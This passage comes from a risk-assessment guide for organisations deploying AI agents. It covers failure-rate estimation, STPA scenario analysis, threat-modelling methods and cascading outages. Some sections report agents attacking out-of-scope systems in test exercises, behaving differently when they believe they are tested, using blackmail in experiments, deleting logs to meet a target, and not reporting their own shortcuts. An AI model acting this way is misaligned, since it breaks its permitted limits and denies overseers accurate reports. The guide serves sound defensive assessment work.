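A deployer can estimate some frequencies by running the agent on its own tasks. The difficulty is that a serious failure may be too rare to appear in the test. Suppose the agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

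(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

With 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At 500 runs a day, that rate would mean one failure every two days on average. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 runs are not enough to show it.

Multiplying the number of live runs in a period by 3/n, where n is the number of clean test runs, gives the most failures the deployer should expect. If the wholesaler wanted to show that this was no more than one serious failure a year, at 500 live runs a day (182,500 a year), it would need about 547,500 clean test runs. That is three years of runs at the same rate. For most firms it would be cheaper to limit the damage a failure can do.

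If the test produces one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n. A deployer that fixes the fault and reports the remaining runs as a clean record understates the risk. The repaired agent needs a new test, because the repair could have introduced another fault.

The 3/n rule also requires the runs to be independent and to resemble the live work. Suppose the 3,000 runs are 30 tasks repeated 100 times each. If failures depend mainly on the task, the test covers only 30 cases, and the upper bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. A malfunction that depends on a rare supplier code can appear only if one of the 30 tasks contains that code.

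Runs can also affect one another. In UK AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Even if all 44 clean runs of the other five models had been independent runs of a single model, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 7%. Those runs were split among five models, so UK AISI's data provide very little evidence about whether any one of them is safer than Sol.

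### When the test differs from the job

More runs will not help if the agent behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested, a tendency called *evaluation awareness*. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. On that evidence, a test would make an agent look safer than it is.

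Anthropic's later results suggest the opposite. To study the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise in which the only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had treated some part of the situation as fake. The situation was in fact simulated, so the same model might act less harmfully in a real deployment.

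Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems, so an assessor cannot correct test results for evaluation awareness by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Anthropic adds that its 82% is probably higher than an ordinary test would produce, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Tests can also omit the situations that cause trouble. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no permitted solution. UK AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. The problem also occurs outside hacking. When Anthropic gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

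A deployer should therefore include some impossible tasks in its own tests. The wholesaler could ask the agent to order an item that no approved supplier stocks. The agent should report that it could not place the order. Ordering from an unapproved supplier, or ordering a different item under the same code, would count as a failure even if the customer would have been happy with the order.

The deployer should count these failures from the ordering software's records, because the agent's own report may leave them out. UK AISI tested models for cheating, meaning taking a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut. It found that every model tested attempted this, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked.

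### Choosing a frequency

A trial on the deployer's own work is probably the best way to estimate how often common malfunctions happen. If staff check 3,000 proposed orders and find six wrong ones, the estimated error rate is 0.2%, or about one wrong order a day if the agent handles 500 orders daily. The deployer should repeat the trial after any change to the model, the instructions or the connections.

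No comparable figure exists for misalignment in ordinary commercial use. Developers publish judgements of risk, but often for a different kind of loss. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An agent could ruin the wholesaler through actions that fall far below that threshold.

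The assessor can try several trigger frequencies and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the agent's account can only read the customer database, and the assessor puts the chance that a misaligned agent destroys the records at one in 1,000. Even ten triggers a year would then mean one loss a century, so the wholesaler can decide without knowing the frequency. If the account can delete records and the chance is one in two, one trigger every ten years would mean a loss every 20 years, and ten triggers a year would mean five losses a year. The decision then depends heavily on a frequency that nobody has measured, and the wholesaler would do better to remove the delete permission than to argue about the estimate.

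### Does assuming failure rule out every deployment?

An assessor can assume that an agent will fail and still approve it, because the harm is limited to what the agent can reach. Assuming the worst outcome imaginable would lead the assessor to reject every agent, since any agent might fail.

Suppose the wholesaler's software limits the agent to 30 orders a day of at most $2,000 each, and the agent has no other effective permissions. However badly it fails, it cannot order more than $60,000 of unwanted stock in a day. If staff review the orders every morning and can still cancel them, the owner might reasonably accept this risk. The owner would be much less likely to accept the same model, with the same assumed failure, if it also had the reporting tool described earlier, because it could use that tool to delete the production database and destroy the firm's records.

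This limit is only as reliable as the deployer's knowledge of what the agent can reach. Anthropic's evaluation agents were supposed to reach only a practice network, but they could reach the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the exercises knew it. A deployer should test each important boundary by trying to cross it from the agent's own account, rather than rely on a setting or a supplier's description. The deployer should also count people as within the agent's reach if it can contact them. In UK AISI's case, an agent could contact the software project's maintainer and ask for approval, even though the maintainer had no connection to the exercise.

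Some useful agents need such broad access that the worst case remains unacceptable. An agent that repairs live servers, for example, may need permission to restart or delete them. Limiting its access alone cannot make that deployment safe enough, so the deployer has to show that failures are rarely triggered or that safeguards will work after the agent has failed. That requires much stronger evidence than a few thousand clean runs.

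## Turning an assumed failure into concrete scenarios

"The agent fails" is too vague a scenario to assess. Nobody can estimate the damage or choose a safeguard until the assessor has written down what the agent does when it fails, which systems change as a result and what the organisation loses.

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance describes a software-update agent that deletes firewall logs at a malicious insider's request. The agent could also delete them unprompted. Suppose a firm judges the agent by the share of devices it has patched. A patch won't install on 40 devices because their disks are full, so the agent deletes the firewall logs to make room. The guidance calls this kind of behaviour *specification gaming*, in which an agent meets its target in a way that defeats the target's purpose.

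### A template for one scenario

Each scenario needs eight entries:

| Field | What to record | The update agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Misalignment or malfunction, and the form it takes | Misalignment: the agent pursues a high patch rate at the expense of security |
| Action | One thing the agent does | It deletes the firewall logs on 40 devices |
| Authority used | The account or permission that allows the action | Write access to the whole file system, which the agent has for installing patches |
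| First system affected | What the action changes directly | The firewall logs |
| Later systems | Whatever relies on the first system, including people | Monitoring software has nothing to read, so security staff get no alerts |
| Loss | The harm, and who suffers it | An intruder copies customer data unnoticed, and the firm cannot tell whose |
| Time available | How long staff have to prevent the loss once they notice | None for log entries made since the last nightly copy |
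| Evidence | What supports each link in the chain | A test deletion from the agent's account succeeded, but nobody has tested the monitoring software |

Staff can only start responding to a problem once they notice it. If a loss becomes unavoidable four hours after the agent acts and staff take six hours to notice, they cannot prevent the loss, however quickly they could stop the agent.

The evidence entry keeps readers from mistaking a plausible story for a fact. Here the firm knows that the agent can delete the logs, but only assumes that the monitoring software would not raise an alarm. Some monitoring software does raise one when a log stops arriving, and a short test would show whether the firm's does.

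### Finding scenarios with STPA

The template does not specify which scenarios to write. Assessors can find them using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The joint guidance recommends STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec, for agents because their risks often come from interactions between components rather than a single flaw.

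The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem. On this view, accidents can happen even when no component breaks. In the update case, for example, the file system correctly carries out a valid command from an authorised account.

The assessor starts by listing the losses that stakeholders are unwilling to accept. For the update agent, these might be exposure of customer data (L-1) and interruption of the business (L-2). "Agent error" is a cause of losses, so it does not belong on the list.

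Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas use the word more narrowly than most people do, for a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The operators of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Similarly, the firm cannot choose when an intruder arrives, but it can keep its logs:

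H-1: The firm has no complete record of its network traffic [L-1].

Leveson and Thomas advise against using words such as "unsafe" to describe a hazard, because the description should specify what unsafe means. They also suggest combining hazards when there are more than about seven to ten, because gaps are harder to see in a long list. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the loss of human control over AI, lists eight hazards.

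Inverting a hazard produces a constraint. In this case, the firm must keep a complete record of its traffic. If it fails to do so, a second constraint requires it to detect the gap and limit the harm. Both constraints leave out solutions such as a backup server, because naming one this early can lead the assessor to overlook a better one.

The assessor then draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. The administrator tells the agent which patches to install and can pause it. The agent installs patches and deletes files on the devices. The devices send results to the agent, the agent reports to the administrator, and the firewall logs go to the security team. The map of connections already shows most of the commands but may not show the feedback. Adding the feedback to the diagram shows that deleting the logs also cuts off the security team's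 information, and that the administrator learns what happened only from the agent.

For each command, the assessor considers four ways in which it could be hazardous. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists them as a necessary command that the controller does not give, an unsafe command that it does give, a command at the wrong time, and one that stops too soon or continues too long. Wrong order usually goes with wrong timing. The update agent has two main commands:

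| Kind of unsafe control action | Install a patch | Delete old files |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent skips an urgent patch, leaving a known weakness open | The agent lets a disk fill up, and the firewall can no longer write to its log |
| Wrongly given | The agent installs a patch that stops the payment software from running | The agent deletes firewall logs that the security team needs |
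| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent restarts a server during working hours, or patches every device before the test group | The agent deletes logs before the nightly copy |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops halfway, leaving a device that won't start | The agent continues past the files it was meant to remove and into recent records |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because the same command can be safe at another time. Deleting a log, for example, may be routine after the nightly copy. An example on slides published by IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, is a computer that closes a chemical reactor's water valve while the catalyst valve is open.

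People give commands too, so the administrator's commands also need a table. Its most important entry is probably "does not pause the agent, because its reports look normal".

The last step is to ask why each unsafe action might happen. Leveson and Thomas look both for reasons why a controller would give an unsafe command and for reasons why a safe command might not have its intended effect. Thomas adds that accidents often occur when the controller has a wrong model of the thing it controls. The agent might delete the firewall logs for several reasons:

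- It treats the log folder as temporary files from an earlier installation, which is a malfunction.
- It puts its patch rate ahead of security, which is misalignment.
- Its instructions say "clear old files" without saying which files to keep. This is a misconfiguration.
- It correctly asks for the removal of temporary files, but an old script on some devices empties the log folder as well.

Removing the agent's write access to the logs would prevent all of these except possibly the script, which may run under its own account. The misconfiguration is the only one that clearer instructions would certainly fix.

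STPA does not focus on how likely a risk is, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) points out, so the assessor has to estimate that separately. It can also produce a lot of documentation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that analyzing a small system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

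### How other methods compare

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older engineering method in which the analyst asks how each component could fail and what would follow. The other common methods come from security. An attack tree has an attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it as branches. STRIDE, from Microsoft, sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

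MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists the main risks to language-model applications and to agents. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) presents MAESTRO, a framework designed for agents that divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the marketplace where agents meet users.

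| Method | Starts from | Finds | Misses when there is no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Losses | Harmful commands and missing feedback, even if every part works | Little in principle, but it gives no likelihoods |
| FMEA | Components | The effects of a part that breaks or gives wrong output | Harm from parts that all work as intended |
| Attack tree | An attacker's goal | Routes to that goal | Harm that no attacker would want |
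| STRIDE | The software's parts and six kinds of threat | Weaknesses such as excessive privileges | A permitted action that the agent takes for a bad reason |
| MITRE ATLAS | Known attack techniques | Ways to attack the model and its data | The agent's own errors |
| OWASP lists | Common threats | Weaknesses in tools, memory and identity | Errors that match no entry, and effects specific to the firm |
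| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system | Threats within and between layers | Most malfunctions, since most entries assume an attacker |

Huang criticises the older methods for leaving out agents whose goals diverge from their purpose, but MAESTRO's own entry on goals describes attackers who manipulate those goals. A few of its entries need no attacker, such as sensitive data leaking through a badly configured monitoring dashboard. For the rest, an assessor can find more scenarios by asking whether the agent could do by mistake what the attacker does on purpose. This works well for tool misuse, but not for model theft.

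Microsoft's advice is inconsistent on whether scenarios should include accidents. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells teams to consider adversaries and also accidents, including users relying too heavily on wrong answers. *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter guide, tells them to map misuse scenarios "based on adversarial intent".

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, presented in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), includes the agent's own failures. The researchers developed it at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and a Singapore university, partly because they considered MAESTRO and an OWASP paper on agents too complex for developers without security training. An ARC risk combines an element of the system, a type of failure and a resulting harm. The element can be a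 component, a design choice or a capability such as managing files. The failure can be the agent's own, manipulation from outside, or a malfunction in a tool or resource. For example, combining file management, agent failure and damage to data gives the risk "overwriting or deleting database tables or files".

ARC is quicker than STPA and better suited to a firm that has to assess many agents. However, its entries are shorter than a full scenario and do not trace the damage from one named system to the next, so the assessor still has to add the authority used, the systems affected later and the time available.

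There is little evidence on which method finds the most hazards in AI systems. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares STPA with DeepSTPA, an extension that also covers the development process and the inner functions of the machine-learning software. DeepSTPA found more hazards than ordinary STPA, but it was more complex and took longer. The researchers were judging their own method, and an analysis that examines more control actions will almost inevitably produce more findings.

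*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) presents three FMEA and three STPA analyses of the development of text-to-image systems. The lead author spent about 10 to 12 hours on each, although a team new to either method would probably need longer. The study is useful evidence of how long the analyses take, but weaker evidence of which method finds more, because the same person led all six and could carry ideas from one to another.

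In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied Google's protocol for payments by AI agents. They compared 48 threats they derived with MAESTRO against those from STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply STRIDE. Both sets of threats start from attackers, so the comparison cannot show which method is better at finding an agent's own failures. They also warn that a valid signature does not prove that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because an attacker can manipulate the information the agent relied on beforehand. This warning applies without an attacker too, since an agent that misread a catalogue could produce an equally valid signature for the wrong item.

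The case for using STPA here therefore depends more on its starting point, which requires no attacker, than on proof that it finds more problems. The security lists are still worth checking afterwards, particularly for the separate security assessment.

### Rating severity and persistence

The assessor then needs to rank the scenarios. Stix and colleagues use severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing the AI system from doing more and by stopping the process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up.

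They distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event at $1 billion, and is adjusted for inflation. To develop the three degrees of loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were specific enough to estimate their economic cost. Eight of those were bounded and four were strict.

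Almost every scenario in an ordinary firm will be a deviation, so the deployer has to rank them on its own severity scale, preferably in money or the number of people harmed. The three degrees are more useful to an electricity company or a large bank, where the assessor should ask whether a deviation could grow into something worse. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario can cascade from one degree to another.

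They also used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so their 12 cases cannot show how the two might differ. In the update scenario, an administrator can stop the agent in a minute by disabling its account, which makes persistence low, but the deleted logs may be gone for good. The deployer should separately record how long it takes to stop the agent, to stop whatever the agent set in motion, and to restore what was lost.

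### Why multiplying scores misleads

Many organisations score impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them. FMEA traditionally also multiplies by a third score for how hard the failure is to detect. These scores are ordinal, meaning they rank items without showing how far apart they are.

Suppose a firm ranks risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. A $2,000 problem that happens every week gets a 2 for impact and a 5 for likelihood, so it scores 10. A $5 million loss that the firm expects once in 20 years gets a 5 for impact and a 1 for likelihood, so it scores 5. The weekly problem ranks higher, although it costs $104,000 a year while the rare loss averages $250,000 a year and could also close the firm. The rare loss is 2,500 times as large as the weekly one, but its impact score is only 2.5 times as high.

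The graph that Stix and colleagues use can mislead a careless reader in a similar way. It runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step multiplies the damage by the same factor. A loss of $1 million would score about 41 and one of $1.4 billion about 62, a score only about 50% higher for a loss 1,400 times as large.

Microsoft raises a different objection, that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood can be falsely reassuring, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global system. This is a warning against using the likelihood per interaction instead of per year. At the wholesaler's 500 orders a day, a one-in-a-million error would occur about once every five and a half years.

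Microsoft's alternative, which also makes sense for small firms, is to use impact to decide which risks to address first and likelihood to decide the type of response. Frequent failures need automatic controls, while a person may be able to handle rare, severe ones. The assessor should check that the person would have time to step in, since PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

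### Which scenarios to keep

Khoo and colleagues set separate minimum scores for impact and likelihood instead of multiplying the two. In one of their hypothetical examples, a company's agent for researching topics on the web has 38 applicable risks. The company keeps only those that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls. For an agent that writes and deploys simple web apps, it lowers the likelihood minimum to 3 and keeps 25 of 48 risks.

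This makes the work manageable, but the research agent's likelihood minimum would discard a catastrophic risk that scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, while keeping a moderate one that scored 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Khoo and colleagues also suggest including only risks supported by research or industry cases. That excludes idle speculation, but also failures nobody has seen yet.

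A safer rule is to keep every scenario whose loss meets the deployer's definition of severe, however unlikely it is. Less severe scenarios stay if they happen often enough for their combined losses to matter. The assessor can drop a severe scenario if the map shows no path to the loss and a test run from the agent's account confirms this, and should record the reason.

Scenarios with the same action, authority and loss can share one entry that lists several causes. But misalignment and malfunction should have separate entries if a misaligned agent would respond differently from a malfunctioning one after a safeguard blocked it.

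Some actions don't need an estimate. Microsoft advises teams to decide early what a system should never do, regardless of the benefit. The firm with the update agent might rule out deleting audit records.

### When the list is complete enough

No method can prove that a list of scenarios is complete, but a reviewer can check for obvious gaps. Every cell of the control-action table should contain an entry or a reason why none applies. Every loss and every irreversible action that the agent's effective permissions allow should appear in at least one scenario. The list should cover both misalignment and malfunction.

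The assessor can then ask a few people who did not help write the list, such as a database administrator and someone who handles customer complaints, how they think the agent could cause trouble. If their answers only repeat actions, systems and losses already on the list, the list is probably good enough for a decision. If they name a new loss, the assessor returns to the start of the STPA.

A language model can help fill in the tables. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at working through a checklist of six problems: an action that is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. It still left reviewing the results to people. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to this kind of tool and identifies hazards such as a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed with validation errors unresolved.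 An assessor who uses such a tool should check its entries against the real system, especially any claim that a cell does not apply.

### How assessments fail

Many weak assessments consist of threats copied from a published list. An entry such as "Tool misuse: high" could describe any agent and does not help anyone choose a safeguard. A quick check is to substitute the name of another agent in the firm. If the scenario still makes sense, it is too general. "The update agent deletes the firewall logs on 40 devices through its write access" passes this check because it would make no sense for the wholesaler's ordering agent.

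Other scenarios stop at the first affected system. For example, "the agent deletes logs" leaves out who reads those logs, so a serious failure can look like a minor housekeeping error. The assessor should ask the owner of each affected system what depends on it, and follow the dependencies until they lead to a loss or to something that demonstrably stops the failure from spreading.

The easiest scenario to overlook is one in which the agent's own report is false. Assessors tend to assume that when an agent does something wrong, staff will find out, often from the agent itself. UK AISI found that models did not reliably report their own shortcuts, which is reason enough to write at least one false-report scenario for every agent.

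Suppose a patch fails on 12 devices and the update agent reports that all of them are up to date. The administrator closes the job. The firm's vulnerability scanner takes its list of unpatched devices from the same report, so it skips the 12, and they stay exposed until an intruder finds one. The administrator and the scanner both followed their normal process, but they relied on the same false report.

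The joint guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. In this case, these checks would work only if the update agent could not delete the logs, so the guidance's advice to keep agents from writing to them is just as important.

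## How failures spread through connected software

To fill in the "later systems" entry of a scenario, the assessor needs to know how one failed program can bring down another. Most of the ways this happens don't involve AI. If the wholesaler's agent overloads the stock database, the programs that depend on it fail just as they would if a badly written script had caused the overload.

The map of the agent's access shows only part of how failures can spread, because its arrows record what one thing can change, command or impersonate. The assessor also needs "depends on" arrows, from each program to whatever it needs to work. Network scientists and software engineers have developed simple models of how failures travel between connected components. These models show which features to look for in the map, though they cannot predict a particular firm's next outage.

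### Overload

A component can fail because it takes over a failed neighbour's work. Suppose four servers each handle 100 requests a second and can handle at most 125. If one fails, the other three receive about 133 each, so they exceed their limit and fail too. With ten such servers, the remaining nine would receive only about 111 each, and the failure would not spread.

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, studied this process in networks with thousands of nodes. A node's load is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it, and its limit is

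capacity = (1 + α) × normal load

where α is the spare capacity as a fraction of the normal load. The four servers have an α of 0.25. In general, n equal servers that share the work evenly survive the loss of one if α is at least 1/(n − 1), which for four servers is a third.

Motter and Lai removed one node, recalculated the paths, removed every node that was now over capacity, and repeated this until nothing more failed. When they chose the first node at random, the failure rarely spread, because most nodes carried little traffic. When they chose one with a very high load and gave every node 20% spare capacity (α = 0.2), the cascade shut down or cut off more than 3,000 of about 5,000 nodes. The damage was still substantial when every node could carry twice its normal load. But in a network where every node had exactly three links, no cascade started even with only 5% spare capacity.

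Average spare capacity is therefore a poor guide to safety. The assessor should find the components that carry the most traffic and check whether the agent can stop or overload any of them. Motter and Lai were considering deliberate attacks, but an agent can also remove a heavily loaded node by restarting the busiest database server at midday.

The next component to fail may also be far from the first. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies a version of the same model in which links fail instead of nodes, and shows that looking only at nearby components is not enough to judge the effect of one breakdown. Checking only the systems directly connected to the agent could therefore miss one that would fail.

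Real servers can do worse than the model, because an overloaded server may lose capacity. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, a group of servers handles 1,000 requests a second. Another group fails, and demand on the first group rises to 1,200. The servers run out of resources and start to crash, so the number of requests they complete falls well below 1,000.

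### Thresholds

Some components can tolerate one failed neighbour but not several. A database with five copies might stop accepting changes once three are unreachable. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) assumes that a component with k neighbours fails once at least a fraction φ of them have failed. He developed the model mainly to explain fads and other social behaviour, but related models describe failures in power grids.

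A component with k neighbours fails when a single neighbour fails if 1/k ≥ φ. Watts calls such components vulnerable, and with φ = 0.18 they are the ones with up to five neighbours. A small failure can grow into a very large one only if the vulnerable components form a connected group that extends through much of the network. Once the failure has spread through that group, components that could survive one failed neighbour have several, and they fail too.

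Adding connections to a network at first makes large cascades possible, because failures have more routes, but eventually makes them rarer, because one failed neighbour has less effect on a component that has many. The risk is easiest to underestimate in networks just short of the point where large cascades become impossible. Watts simulated a network of 1,000 components with an average of 6.14 neighbours each and disturbed it 1,000 times. Only one disturbance set off a large cascade, which spread through the whole system, and nothing at the start distinguished that disturbance from the others.

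A firm that has survived hundreds of small failures might still be at risk of a very large one. A clean test record likewise doesn't rule out a rare failure, but the firm's risk depends on how its systems are connected as well as on the agent.

Having many connections reduces the effect of each failure only when the connected systems can substitute for one another. If the ordering software needs the stock database, the login service and the payment system to all be working, each additional dependency gives it another way to fail.

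### Mutual dependence

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009 preprint, published 2010) models two networks in which each node needs one partner in the other network and has to stay connected to the main body of its own.

The failure then spreads back and forth between the two networks. When some nodes in network A fail, their partners in network B stop working. The failures also cut other nodes off from the main body of A, so those stop too, along with their partners in B. The losses in B cut off more of its nodes, which stop along with their partners in A. This repeats until no more nodes are cut off.

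For large random networks with an average of k links per node, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated the critical share of nodes that must survive the initial failure:

- One network alone: 1/k
- Two that depend on each other: 2.4554/k

A single network with four links per node keeps a connected main body until 75% of its nodes have failed at random. A pair of such networks that depend on each other collapses after losing about 39% of its nodes, and does so more suddenly. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network's main body shrinks continuously to nothing. The pair still has about 31% of its nodes working just before the critical point, but almost none just after it.

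Highly connected nodes help a single network survive random failures, but they help much less when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails when that node does.

In a diagram of a firm's software, mutual dependence appears as a loop of "depends on" arrows. For example, a login service might keep its accounts in a database that accepts only connections the login service has approved. If both stop, neither can restart until the other is running. An agent that restarts one of them for routine maintenance could cause a long outage.

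### Retry storms

Programs often repeat a failed request, which makes sense when the failure is brief. In Google's example, a database sits behind three layers: code in the user's browser, a front-end server and a back-end server. Each layer makes up to four attempts. One click can therefore produce four calls to the front end, 16 to the back end and 64 to the database:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

The database receives all 64 only if every attempt fails. If it rejects each call independently with probability q, the average number of calls per click is 1 + q + q² + … + q⁶³:

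| Share of calls that fail | Average database calls per click |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 47 |
| 100% | 64 |

Retries add little work while most calls succeed, but they add the most when the database is close to complete failure and least able to handle it.

An agent that tries each failed tool call four times adds another layer of retries and raises the maximum number of attempts to 256. It may also reword a request or switch to another tool, so software that counts identical requests could miss some of its retries.

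Google recommends retrying at only one layer, waiting longer after each failure, and adding a random delay so that callers do not all retry at once. It also suggests limiting total retries, for example to 60 a minute for each running program. An agent's deployer should enforce that limit in the software that passes on the agent's tool calls rather than in the agent's instructions.

### Failures that outlast their cause

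Retries can keep a system down after someone has fixed the original problem. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021), which draws on a decade of experience with very large systems, calls this a *metastable* failure. A temporary shock pushes the system into a bad state, and the system's own feedback keeps it there. These failures can happen without broken hardware, configuration errors or software bugs, and they often come from features meant to make a system more efficient or reliable. They are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

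A follow-up paper by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, examined how common these failures are. In an example from Huang's slides (2022), a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second receives 700. Interference from other work temporarily reduces its capacity to 600. Callers retry, which doubles the load to 1,400. Capacity then returns to 1,000, but the service stays overloaded.

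A long queue can keep a service overloaded. Each caller waits, gives up and sends the request again, while the service keeps working on requests that callers have abandoned. Every answer arrives too late, so callers send every request twice and the queue never clears. Unless the retries change, new requests would have to fall below 500 a second to end the overload, even though the service originally handled 700 without difficulty.

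Crashes can have the same effect. In another of Google's examples, a service that works at 10,000 requests a second begins to crash at 11,000. Reducing demand to 9,000 will almost certainly not end the crashes, because only some of the servers are running at any moment. If only 10% are healthy, demand has to fall to about 1,000.

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures (21 in the slides), at both large cloud providers and smaller firms. These counts don't give a useful failure rate, because firms choose which incidents to publish and some reports probably leave out the feedback that kept the outage going. Amazon Web Services provides better evidence, though from only one company: four of its 15 major outages in a decade were metastable.

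Switching off the agent may therefore not end the outage. For any scenario in which the agent overloads a system, the assessor should ask how staff would reduce the load after the agent has stopped, and whether they have ever tried it.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software, called a sensor, that watches a computer for signs of attack. The company regularly sends sensors small configuration files with new rules about what to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

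CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describe what happened:

1. In February, the company released a sensor version with a new type of rule. The definition of the rule had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The test rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The first rules released to customers, in March and April, worked normally for the same reason.
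3. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, and approved it.
4. Sensors tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of the list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.
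5. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Some machines kept crashing before they could download the corrected version, and people had to repair them by hand. About 99% of sensors were online again by 29 July.

The CrowdStrike crashes were a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail together because they share a weakness. They did not spread from one machine to another, and a backup server with the same sensor and the same file would not have helped. The cascade came afterwards, in the services that depended on the crashed machines. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of all Windows machines were affected and attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by organisations that run critical services.

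CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither protection covered the configuration files. The company has since started releasing those files in stages too and given customers more control over when they receive them.

The company's reports do not attribute the error to an AI agent. But an agent with permission to publish these files could have started the same outage with one rule, and the checking program would have approved it. The software-update agent described earlier could cause a similar outage on a smaller scale by sending a bad patch to every device in a firm. The deployer can limit this by letting the agent update a few devices first and giving it access to the rest only after those have run normally for a set time. Something other than the agent should decide whether the first devices have run normally.

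An agent could also have made the recovery worse. If its goal was to maximize the number of machines online, it might have repeatedly restarted crashing machines or removed the security software from every machine it could reach.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region disrupted thousands of sites and apps, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. The failure began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

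Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One automated component writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans, so that the service can keep going if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two of them interfered with each other:

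1. One Enactor fell far behind while applying a plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the previous one, but did not check again.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
3. The first Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its own, which was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan. At 11:48 pm Pacific time, this removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

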